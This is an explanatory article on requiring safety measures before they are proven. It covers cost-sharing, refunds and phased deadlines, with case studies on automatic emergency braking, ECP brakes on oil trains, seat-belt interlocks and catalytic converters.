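# Requiring safety measures before they are proven: industry objections, guarantees, cost-sharing and phased deadlines

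## What counts as an unproven safety measure, and three ways to share its risk

An unproven safety measure is a device, test or practice that a government requires before anyone has shown how well it works in real use. Governments have long imposed such requirements in transport and wildlife protection, and lawmakers are now considering them for companies that develop advanced AI. Firms tend to object that they will pay for the measure whether or not it works. Governments have responded by promising to limit a firm's loss if the measure fails, by paying part of the cost, or by phasing in the requirement over several years.

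A recent case is the American rule on automatic emergency braking, a system that senses an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, ordered carmakers to fit it to every new car and light truck from 1 September 2029. Most new cars already had some form of it, but *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets a much more demanding standard. The system must react to pedestrians as well as vehicles, including in the dark, and on the test track it must keep the car from touching the obstacle at speeds of up to 100 km/h. No car that NHTSA tested in 2020 met all of these requirements. NHTSA proposed moving the date to 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*,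 a press release of 24 November 2026. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final.

### Efficacy, feasibility and cost

Efficacy is how much a measure reduces the harm it targets. For the braking rule, NHTSA estimated that compliance would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. Feasibility is whether firms can build and install the measure by the deadline, regardless of how well it works. Cost is what firms spend on it, which NHTSA estimated at about $354 million a year. That includes about $282 million for better software in every new vehicle and $72 million for a second sensor in the 5% that lack the hardware. The agency valued the benefits at between $6.2 billion and $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate.

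The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, and it objects to the rule's cost, efficacy and feasibility. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, in the National Law Review, reports that its president, John Bozzella, said in November 2024 that the rule would make vehicles more expensive and "won't really improve driver or pedestrian safety". In the lawsuit, the association mainly argues that the rule is practically impossible to carry out with the technology available, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Two more years may give carmakers time to develop a measure they cannot yet build, but the delay would help with a measure that they can build and that saves nobody only if someone used the time to find out that it doesn't work.

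A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that existing technology cannot yet meet. American law allows such rules for cars if the standard is practicable, meets the need for safety and uses objective terms. NHTSA (2024), a second notice under the same title, answered the carmakers' petitions and conceded that the braking rule was technology-forcing. It held that the rule was still practicable because the law does not require any single existing car to pass every test. NHTSA relied largely on evidence that cars were improving. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, 10% of 2023 models avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models.

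That forecast now looks too hopeful. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. But the presidency had changed hands since the forecast, and safety campaigners reject the agency's reasoning for the extension. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes one group that calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" and finds it odd because the department is hurrying self-driving cars on to the road, and those also rely on automatic braking.

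### Three senses of "unproven"

People who call a measure unproven may mean that it does not exist yet. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require, within three years, technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver (without any action by the occupants) and stops or limits the car. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes that involved a driver over the alcohol limit. But NHTSA told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that it had found nothing in production that could passively detect alcohol at the legal limit, and that it had no finished procedure for testing such a device.

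Accuracy is a major problem. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that a drunk-driving detector with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of errors, stranding sober drivers or letting drunk ones drive. (One error per thousand trips would be about 227 million errors, well above the agency's range.) Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* criticizes the law on this ground and argues for simpler methods. Nobody can observe how well a measure works at this stage, and the duty to act falls on the regulator before any firm. NHTSA has missed its deadline, which the law lets it postpone for up to three years, with a yearly report to Congress.

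A measure may instead exist but not have been tested in use, as with the stricter form of automatic braking. IIHS estimates, cited by NHTSA, show that weaker systems already on the road reduce front-to-rear crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%. The evidence for the stricter systems consists of track results and a calculation based on them. NHTSA based its estimate of benefits on the best performer in its tests, and acknowledged that real roads vary in ways that no efficient test can reproduce. The estimate of 362 lives saved is a forecast about a fleet that carmakers have yet to build, though it is far better supported than any forecast anyone could make for alcohol detectors.

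A measure may also work but have unknown side effects. For example, a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind. The Alliance argued that the no-contact standard would make such false braking more common, because a car that must avoid every collision has to decide earlier whether to brake. In its simulation of one test, where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond, less than a human driver following behind would need. The Alliance complained that NHTSA should have tried to quantify the risk, and cited early airbags, which could injure people by the force of their inflation.

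NHTSA replied that the data did not exist and that the carmakers had not supplied any. It assumed that false braking would be as frequent as in existing cars and added two track tests for it. It also reasoned that some extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits, which it put at 17 to 21 times the costs. That margin is wide, but the carmakers dispute the assumption that false braking will not become more frequent, and the agency has since asked the public for data on it. There is a little evidence of the problem in heavier vehicles, which this rule does not cover. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* mentions 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, which NHTSA has been investigating since 2023.

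If false braking proves dangerous in cars, the manufacturer pays for the recall. NHTSA said explicitly that this applies even if the fault arose from an honest attempt to meet the standard. Carmakers therefore bear the risk of side effects from a system the government requires them to install.

### Prescribing a measure and prescribing a result

A regulator can prescribe the measure itself (fit this device, run this test) or require a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. The braking rule does both. Every car must have a warning system and a braking system that operate between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. The car must also avoid contact in track tests, but NHTSA does not specify when or how hard it must brake in those tests.

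Whether the law prescribes a device or a result determines who bears the risk of failure. If it prescribes a device, a firm that installs it has complied even if the device saves nobody. The firm has wasted its money and the public still suffers the harm, but the firm owes nothing further under the law. If the law prescribes a result, a firm that cannot achieve it may not sell the car, however much it has spent trying. But the firm can choose the cheapest method and has a reason to look for better ones.

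A rule that requires results also needs a test whose outcome both sides can predict. NHTSA interprets the American statute to mean that a manufacturer must be able to know with certainty, when it certifies a car, whether the car will pass. This is one reason the alcohol rule is stuck and the braking rule uses track tests with dummies instead of crash counts. A car can pass a track test and still do badly on the road in conditions that the test leaves out.

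Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA for a less strict requirement that would tolerate contact at low speed, such as up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused. It calculated that for pedestrians, the change would mean 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death, a loss worth $179.1 million or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian braking. Nobody estimated how much easier a slightly laxer test would have made the systems to build by 2029, or how much less prone to false braking they would have been.

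### Why a firm may refuse a measure that society should want

Firms adopt some safety measures willingly. In 2016 twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make low-speed automatic braking standard, and by 2022 about 90% of new light vehicles had some automatic braking. Buyers have a reason to pay for a system that protects them. NHTSA was less sure that the market would adopt pedestrian braking as quickly, since it protects people outside the car. When most of the benefit goes to strangers, a measure can be unprofitable for a firm even though it is well worth having for society.

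In this invented example, a safety measure costs a firm 10 a year and has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it avoids harm worth 100 a year; if not, it avoids none. The firm captures a tenth of any benefit, say through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Before the cost, society's expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30 a year, three times the cost, while the firm's is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The firm refuses because it would have an expected loss of 7 a year.

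One remedy is cost-sharing, in which the state, customers or an industry fund pay part of the cost of a required measure. With a 70% subsidy, the firm pays 3 for an expected gain of 3, so it breaks even on average, and the public pays 7. Another is a guarantee, which limits what the firm loses if the measure fails or the rule later changes. If the government refunds the whole cost on failure, the firm pays 10 only when the measure works, and then it also gains 10. The government has a 0.7 chance of paying 10, so it also pays 7 on average.

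The subsidy and the refund have different effects when the firm disagrees with the government about the chance of success. Suppose the firm puts it at 0.1. Under the subsidy it would pay 3 for an expected return of 1, so it refuses unless the government raises the subsidy to 90%. Under the refund it is still indifferent, because success brings it as much as it paid and failure brings its money back. If *p* is the chance of success, the subsidised firm expects a net gain of 10*p* − 3, while the firm with a refund expects *p* × (10 − 10), which is zero for any *p*. With a refund, the two sides therefore don't have to agree on how likely the measure is to work. If the firm turns out to be right, though, the refund costs the government 9 on average instead of 7. It seems fair for the government to bear the risk that its own estimate is wrong, since it is the one that wants the measure.

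A refund requires the parties to agree in advance on what counts as failure, which is hard for many harms. Crash figures, for example, change for reasons unrelated to brakes, and NHTSA relied on 2019 data because the pandemic might have distorted the figures for 2020 and 2021. A refund also weakens the firm's incentive to make the measure work. Careful installation that raised the measure's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.4 would be worth 1 to the subsidised firm and nothing to the firm with a refund.

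The result also depends on the firm's share of the benefit. If that share were a twentieth instead of a tenth, a successful measure would bring the firm 5 and cost it 10. A full refund for failure would no longer persuade the firm to adopt the measure, and once the measure was in place, the firm would be better off if the measure failed. Measures that mainly protect outsiders are likely to give the firm a share this small, so they need some subsidy as well as a refund.

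### Trying the measure first

A phased requirement takes effect in stages, which can be set by date, by class of firm or by whether a measure has passed a test. The braking rule has one stage, which gives small manufacturers an extra year to comply. NHTSA also proposed introducing some of the pedestrian tests a year after the rest, but dropped this when it gave all manufacturers about five years to comply. Neither stage depends on evidence about whether the measure works.

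A trial changes the expected value of the same invented measure, counting everyone's costs and benefits over two years. The government could require the measure everywhere at once and drop the rule after a year if it fails. The first year is worth 100*p* − 10 on average, and the second adds 90 if the measure works, for an expected total of 190*p* − 10. Or the government could run a one-year trial on a tenth of the sites and require full adoption in year two only if the measure works. The trial year is worth 10*p* − 1 on average, and the second year adds 90 if the measure works, for an expected total of 100*p* − 1.

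| Chance that the measure works | Trial first | Immediate rule, dropped after a year if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4 | −0.5 |

At a chance of 0.3, the trial gives up a good deal of benefit because nine tenths of the sites go without protection for a year. At 0.05, it avoids a small loss and keeps most of the potential benefit. The two policies do equally well at 0.1, where the measure just covers its yearly cost. This assumes that a trial at a tenth of the sites can show within a year whether the measure works, which may not be true for rare accidents.

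The comparison also relies on the assumption that firms stop paying on the day the government drops the rule. Often they cannot, because they have already redesigned a product or rebuilt a plant. Suppose that any site equipped in year one must bear the cost in both years, even if the rule is dropped. The immediate rule is then worth 40 at a chance of 0.3 and −10 at 0.05, while the trial is worth about 28 and 3. The chance at which the two policies are worth the same rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Between those values, the measure is worth its cost on average, but a trial is the better policy because waiting preserves the choice not to spend, which economists call option value.

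Carmakers are in this position with the braking rule. The November 2026 notice, quoted by Land Line, refers to "engineering and marketing decisions made years in advance of vehicle sales" and to the danger that carmakers will be left with models they are not allowed to sell. A firm that spends irreversibly also risks the government changing its mind. Since January 2025 the braking rule has gone through a regulatory freeze, a paused lawsuit and now a proposed postponement, and the National Law Review describes the industry as in limbo. If the postponement goes through, a carmaker that spent early to meet the 2029 date will have gained little over a rival that waited. Only a guarantee against later changes in the rule would cover that loss, because a refund for measures that fail would not apply if the measure works.

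## The case for proof before a requirement

Firms that oppose an unproven measure often ask the government to show that it works before making them pay for it. Some question its efficacy, arguing that it may do nothing, cause harm of its own or keep out something better. Other arguments concern only cost and would apply even if the measure worked perfectly. American railroads made both kinds of argument against a 2015 rule on brakes for oil trains. That dispute is unusually well documented because Congress ordered tests of the brakes and told the government to drop the rule unless it could show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

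### Electronic brakes on oil trains

The driver of an ordinary freight train brakes by lowering the air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train, and each car brakes when the drop reaches it. In an emergency the drop travels at about 950 feet per second, according to the National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Transportation's Plan for Analyzing and Testing* (2017), so it takes more than six seconds to reach the end of a 6,000-foot train. Electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes send an electrical signal to every car at once. If the front of a train derails, the cars behind should slow sooner with ECP brakes, so that fewer of them leave the track and fewer tanks burst.

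In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled down a slope and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Two years later the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, issued safety rules for such trains in *Hazardous Materials* (2015). A train with 70 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid would need electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes to go faster than 30 mph. The requirement would take effect in January 2021 for trains carrying any liquid from the most dangerous group, which includes some crude oil, and in May 2023 for the rest. The department expected costs of up to $664 million over 20 years and benefits of $470 million to $1.1 billion, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2018).

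The railroads had once been keen on ECP brakes. They first tested them in the mid-1990s, and two of the largest railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, later asked for permission to run pilot trains. According to PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2018), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) encouraged the railroads in 2008 by letting trains with ECP brakes travel farther between brake inspections.

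### The railroads' objections

Carl Ice, BNSF's chief executive, told a conference in May 2015 that ECP "remains unproven and unreliable", as Progressive Railroading reported. If he was right, the rule would waste money that could have gone to measures that work. American trains that carried only crude oil or only ethanol already had something better than ordinary air brakes, either extra locomotives farther back (distributed power) or a device on the last car that starts the brakes from the rear on a radio signal. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, argued in an appeal described by PHMSA (2015) that ECP brakes were not materially better than distributed power. On that view, fitting them to about 60,000 tank cars would bring very little benefit.

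Holland & Knight's *Department of Transportation Repeals Controversial Rail Brake Rule* (2017) mentions a broader claim that shorter stopping distances would prevent virtually no accidents. Another option was to run trains more slowly. When the department analyzed past derailments, speed was the best predictor of severity, and a train at 30 mph has 44% less kinetic energy than the same train at 40. No one disputes that slower trains crash less violently, though they delay deliveries and congest the lines.

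A new device can also do harm, as some early airbags did. The National Academies' panel reviewed some laboratory results in which the cars nearest the break in the train seemed to brake less forcefully in the first few seconds with ECP brakes than with air brakes. In later tests, ECP brakes took 0.67 seconds to engage, compared with 0.17 seconds for the first car with air brakes. The panel did not consider the early results definitive, and ECP brakes still performed better overall in simulations that included the longer delay.

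People may also relax other precautions because they trust a protection that doesn't work. Under the 2015 rule, a long oil train could exceed 30 mph only if it had ECP brakes, and the 2008 rule let trains with these brakes go longer between inspections. Both permissions depended on the brakes working. If they worked less well than the department believed, a speed limit with no exception for ECP brakes would have been safer.

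Another worry is that a requirement locks in an early design. ECP brakes work only if every car and locomotive in the train has them, but American railroads exchange cars freely. Holland & Knight report the industry's warning that putting special brakes on some cars would disrupt this exchange. Once owners had fitted tens of thousands of cars, they could have adopted a better system only if it worked with the old one or after the old one wore out. PHMSA did allow other brake systems if the FRA approved them, so the objection is weaker here than against a rule that permits only one device.

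The remaining objections concern only cost. A firm may be liable when a device the government made it install fails. Under American car-safety law, for example, meeting the federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. Firms can reasonably complain about this, but the complaint does not depend on how well the device works, and would be just as valid if it prevented nine accidents in ten.

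Firms also fear losing business to rivals outside the rule. The Dangerous Goods Advisory Council, another industry group, pointed out that Canada had no similar requirement and predicted problems at the border. PHMSA replied that trains from Canada without ECP brakes could continue into the United States at up to 30 mph, the same limit as for American trains without them. Losing business to rivals affects how well a safety requirement works only if the traffic moves to more dangerous carriers.

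### What the tests could show

In December 2015 Congress ordered a physical test of the brakes against the alternatives. It wanted the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to run the test. The Academies declined because they expected it to cost more than $100 million and doubted that they could meet the deadline. That sum is at least a fifth of the department's later estimate for the brakes themselves. The department ran a smaller set of tests instead, and the Academies appointed a panel to review them.

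The department timed the brakes on a stationary train and on a laboratory rack. It then put the timings into a computer model of a 100-car train that derails at 40 mph just behind the locomotives, and ran the model 18 times for each braking system. The National Academies give these results:

| | ECP brakes | Distributed power or end-of-train device | Ordinary air brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars derailed, average | 21.0 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
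| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Likely number of punctured tanks | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Since oil trains already had one of the systems in the middle column, the relevant gain is about one fewer punctured tank per derailment, or 19%. The department's original estimate of 27% was higher because the first model assumed that ECP brakes engage with no delay.

Even the smaller gain is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the difference of 2.1 derailed cars is only about 1.25 times its standard error (a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance), and researchers usually look for about twice. The comparison would be more precise if the department had used the same 18 sets of conditions for each system, but it did not give the panel the settings of each run. It also gave no range of uncertainty for the number of punctures.

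The panel was more concerned about whether the model resembled real derailments. It had asked the department to compare the model with a reasonably large number of them, one by one. The department provided a single case, from Aliceville, Alabama, where the train was on a raised embankment and nearly all the cars ended up on one side of the track. The model assumes flat ground, and it predicted fewer punctures than occurred. The panel also could not tell whether the results would hold at other speeds or for derailments that began farther back in the train.

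The panel concluded that it was "unable to make a conclusive statement" about how ECP brakes compare with other systems in an emergency, not that ECP brakes were no better. All of the department's averages favored ECP brakes, though the panel had little confidence in the model that produced them.

The panel's question was also narrow, because every simulation began with a derailment and so could not show whether stopping sooner would prevent one. There is better evidence that ECP brakes stop trains sooner. PHMSA claimed that they shorten stopping distances by 40 to 60%, and cited a simulation study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The study found that ECP brakes stopped trains better than ordinary air brakes or distributed power. A shorter stop helps only if the driver can see the danger coming, and drivers often can't see a broken rail.

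### Repeal on grounds of cost

Congress had told the department to repeal the requirement unless an updated analysis showed that its benefits exceeded its costs, so any doubt about that favored the railroads. In PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2017), the department announced that the requirement had failed the test. Using a 7% discount rate, it estimated costs over 20 years of $376 million to $492 million and benefits of $131 million to $198 million in its main scenarios. Most of those benefits were savings for the railroads on expenses such as fuel, wheels and inspections. Reduced accident damage accounted for $48 million to $78 million, and the requirement would have broken even only if that amount had been about five or six times as large.

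The benefits were lower partly because rail shipments of crude oil had fallen from a peak of 540,000 tank cars in 2014 to about 210,000 in 2017, so there would be fewer derailments for the brakes to make less severe. PHMSA repealed the requirement in September 2018 without another round of public comment, saying Congress had left it no choice. In October the environmental law group Earthjustice challenged the decision in *Administrative Appeal of the Final Rule* (2018).

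In December the Associated Press found that the department had left out the most common kind of derailment, in which burning fuel damages property without killing large numbers of people. The department's own estimates put the omitted benefit at $48 million to $117 million, roughly as much as all the accident damage it had counted. Officials admitted the mistake and promised a correction, but said that costs were still higher in every scenario. With the omitted benefit included, the net cost was as low as $63 million in one of them. (The news agency's own range for total benefits, $131 million to $374 million, combines a discounted low estimate with an undiscounted high one.)

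The repeal is therefore weak evidence that the brakes don't work. In its analysis, the department assumed that they reduce damage but found the reduction too small to justify the price at the expected level of oil traffic. After the correction, costs exceeded benefits by so little that a recovery in oil shipments or a modestly higher estimate of efficacy might have reversed the result. Supporters also complained that the department may have ignored other benefits, such as fewer runaway trains.

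### The argument after East Palestine

The dispute revived in February 2023, after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The 2015 rule would not have required ECP brakes on that train because it was a mixed freight train with far fewer than 70 cars of flammable liquid. The accident might support a broader requirement, but it is not evidence of what the repealed rule would have achieved.

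The Association of American Railroads' *ECP Brakes Fact Sheet* (March 2023) restates the railroads' case. It correctly reports that the National Academies reached no conclusion about emergency performance. But it claims that they found the department's "approach to mandating ECP brakes over other technologies" "incomplete and unconvincing". In the National Academies' summary, "incomplete and unconvincing" describes the department's efforts to validate its computer model. The panel had no view on whether the government should require the brakes.

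Supporters of the brakes have overstated their case too. *The Railroad Industry Loved Modern Brakes and Safety, Until They Didn’t*, from DeSmog, an outlet that campaigns on the issue, quotes Sarah Feinberg, who headed the FRA when the rule came out: "The science is there, the data is there." There was good evidence that ECP brakes stop trains faster but much less that they keep tanks from bursting after a derailment, and the department had based its safety case largely on the second claim.

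### A device that drivers would not accept

The seat-belt interlock, by contrast, failed because many drivers hated it. Most Americans did not wear seat belts in the early 1970s, so NHTSA required cars built from August 1973 to have either automatic restraints or an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Nearly all manufacturers chose the interlock. More people wore belts in the new cars, but a heavy bag on the front seat could stop the car from starting, and some owners disconnected the system or left the belts permanently fastened behind them. In October 1974, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks.

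Nobody seriously disputed that seat belts save lives, and engineers could easily show that a car with an interlock would not start until the belts were fastened. But the interlock's efficacy also depended on whether millions of owners would put up with it, which no crash test can measure. That is a good argument for trying a measure on ordinary users before requiring it. Besides wasting money, the requirement provoked a backlash that took the option away from later regulators, who might have wanted to try a less irritating version.

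### A standard that carmakers say they cannot meet

Carmakers' main objection to the automatic emergency braking rule is that it isn't feasible. In its lawsuit, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). But Carscoops reports that the group insisted it did not oppose automatic braking or lack confidence in the technology. Its president's claim that the rule would do little for safety is therefore best read as referring to the extra benefit of the stricter standard.

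Feasibility is easier to prove than efficacy. One affordable production car that passed every test would show that the standard is possible to meet, though not that a whole fleet could be ready by 2029. Proving that the standard is infeasible is harder, because a carmaker that fails the tests today may pass them after three more years of work. A firm that asks for proof of feasibility before the government sets a technology-forcing rule is in effect asking the government not to make such rules.

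The government has mostly given the carmakers more time. In January 2025 NHTSA (2025) delayed the amendments it had made to the rule two months earlier. The lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025 at the department's request, and the carmakers did not object. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the department told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to amend the rule. Sidley, another law firm, notes that the department's agenda for the year covers the tests as well as the deadline. A later deadline, such as the proposed move to 2031, would answer the feasibility objection and keep the standard. Easier tests would give up some of the expected benefit, even though nobody has shown that carmakers can't meet the full standard.

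### Who holds the evidence

Regulators often reply to firms that demand proof that the firms hold most of the data and decide whether to share it. PHMSA made this argument at length when it rejected the railroads' appeal in November 2015. The FRA had hired the consultants Booz Allen to collect data on ECP brakes, but let the contract end in 2010, largely because the railroads supplied so little. A Union Pacific official said the company's test trains showed distributed power to be about as good as ECP brakes, but the company never published the data. BNSF was supposed to give the FRA a written report on a test train from April 2015, but by November it had only given a talk.

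The railroads had a reason to publish bad results, since hard evidence of frequent failures would have helped them overturn the rule, which was already in force. But the report they relied on, by a different consultancy, Oliver Wyman, mostly quoted unnamed railroad officials, and PHMSA could not check the failure rates that the report gave. This makes the claim of unreliability less believable, although a company may also withhold data for commercial reasons. In a 2014 presentation, the AAR's own research subsidiary had confirmed many of the benefits that PHMSA claimed, along with some of the difficulties.

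Outside auditors agreed with the regulators about the data but also criticized them. *Train Braking* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only two of five railroads could give the GAO extensive figures to support their complaints about reliability. It also found that the department had published too little about its model for anyone else to reproduce the results, and one researcher had tried and failed. Material Handling Wholesaler's *AAR calls on DOT to withdraw brake rule* quotes the AAR's president, who took the audit as confirmation that the department had "negligible data or testing results" but did not mention that the railroads were partly responsible for the lack of data.

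A government that waits for proof may wait indefinitely if only the firms that would have to pay for the measure can test it at scale. The government can avoid this by requiring those firms to report what happens when they use the measure. The auditors recommended that the department collect such data from the railroads and publish more about its model. The department rejected the advice, saying the auditors had not given enough evidence for it.

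## The case for requiring a measure before it is proven

Supporters of requiring a safety measure before it is proven argue that proof is often missing because nobody has required the measure. A firm has little reason to develop a device that its customers won't pay for, and even less reason to test it thoroughly if good results might lead the government to require it. Supporters say that if the government sets a deadline that firms believe in, firms will have to build the device, and everyone can then see how well it works.

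Car exhaust is a clear example, because drivers suffer very little of the harm from their own pollution. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that in 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote that buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market. In 1967 the federal health secretary testified that emission technology "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they conspired to delay emission controls. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, mentions both the testimony and the lawsuit in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its decision on the rule that followed.

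The argument depends on firms believing that the deadline will hold. In an invented example, developing a device costs a firm 20, and reaching the deadline without it costs 100 in lost sales. The firm will develop the device if it thinks the deadline has more than a 20% chance of holding. But if being ready costs the firm another 30 when the government relaxes the rule, that chance must be above about 38%. Firms can also influence the chance. A government can hardly stop every large carmaker from selling cars, so if none is ready, the deadline will probably move.

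Around 1970, two new American federal agencies imposed technology-forcing rules on the same carmakers at the same time. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call this close to an ideal natural experiment. The carmakers fiercely opposed both rules. Nearly all of them were fitting catalytic converters within five years, but airbags took about two decades to become compulsory.

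### Catalytic converters and the Clean Air Act

In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of at least 90% in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Congress based the limits on health and did not consider cost, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

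*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) points out that the law left the choice of technology to the firms. Most chose the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe in which a metal such as platinum helps burn off the remaining hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Congress also allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. A carmaker applying for a suspension had to show that it had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available.

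Chen and colleagues found that the carmakers complained more about unreasonable cost than about feasibility. Some did say that they could not meet the standard in time, and people often remember them as having called it impossible. A General Motors vice president also told the Senate that public health did not require such low limits. In 1973 Chrysler warned in a full-page newspaper advertisement that the rules could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying and driving a car for five years. The oil company Mobil ran one headed "The $66 billion mistake".

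Chrysler was spending only 10 to 16% as much on emission research as General Motors and Ford, and some people suspected it of stalling. It was smaller and had less money to invest, but a firm that expected the deadline to be postponed would also have had reason to spend little.

### Who had to prove that the standard was feasible

Five carmakers applied for the one-year suspension in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. It had results from 500 test cars, some of which it had obtained by subpoena. Only one of them had met the limits, and nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system for 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted how the cars would perform with a formula:

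emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study feasibility, used a deterioration factor of 2.5, meaning that emissions would rise to two and a half times their original level as the car aged. For Ford's cars the EPA used about 0.8, which meant they would get cleaner, and it never explained why they would not deteriorate. To stay below the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile at the end of the test, a car could emit only about 0.16 grams per mile at 4,000 miles with the academy's factor, but 0.51 with the EPA's.

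The EPA's forecast for General Motors was even more indirect. None of the company's test cars had the kind of converter the EPA considered most effective. The agency estimated how cars without a converter would do with one, relying mainly on tests of the converter in Fords.

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester took the EPA to court. General Motors argued that technology was "available" only if it already existed when a firm applied for the suspension. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because carmakers had about two years before production began and could keep improving their systems in that time. The EPA could therefore rely on a forecast, but it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable.

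The judges divided the burden of proof according to who had the relevant knowledge. The carmakers had the test data, so they had to produce it. Once the data showed that they could not comply, the EPA had to defend the prediction it was using to override the data. The carmakers needed to show only that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable.

The court set this fairly low standard because it thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one. The 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars, so another year at that level would add little pollution. If the new models were expensive and ran badly, drivers might keep older, dirtier cars for longer. A wrong refusal could also harm the car industry, which about one in seven American jobs depended on.

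An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal to suspend the limits by relaxing them later, but could not undo a mistaken suspension once firms had relied on it. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would hurt the firm that had made the most progress, apparently Ford, because its cleaner cars would cost more and drive worse than those of its slower rivals. The judges expected the government to set any relaxed limit at a level that the slowest of the big three could meet, so a firm that foresaw this would have less reason to try hard.

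The court sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973 without ordering a suspension, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a legal reporting service's summary. The court also defended the principle of a short suspension, reasoning that a government can fairly insist on a drastic rule if it has a limited way to excuse firms that tried in good faith to comply and failed.

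### What the deadline achieved

In 1973 the government replaced the 1975 limits with interim ones that were half the limits for 1974. They were 63% below the 1970 limit for hydrocarbons and 56% below it for carbon monoxide. These cuts were large enough that nearly all manufacturers fitted converters to their 1975 cars. In 1977 Congress postponed the original limits again. The dates below come from Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues:

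| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Even in 1981 and 1982, waivers let about a third of gasoline cars emit up to twice the carbon monoxide limit. For nitrogen oxides, Congress settled for a limit of 1.0 gram from 1981, and a later law lowered it to 0.4. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes how firms had not met the law's standards and court disputes had hampered its enforcement. So the deadline put a new device in nearly every car within five years, but the full cuts took much longer.

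Carmakers could hardly have adopted catalytic converters without government help. Lead ruins the catalyst, and in the early 1970s most gasoline contained it. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* explains that from 1974 the EPA required drivers to use unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters. A carmaker acting alone would also have had to persuade oil companies to supply unleaded gasoline.

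The episode also supports the claim that a deadline produces evidence. A carmaker that wanted a suspension had to show the EPA its test results, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the companies had submitted all the data they had. The railroads had much less reason to share their data on ECP brakes when they were voluntary. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA's hearings and assessments between 1972 and 1975 produced information for regulators, carmakers, suppliers and consumer groups. But much of the data was poor. The EPA complained that companies seldom repeated their tests and often failed to explain their adjustments to the cars.

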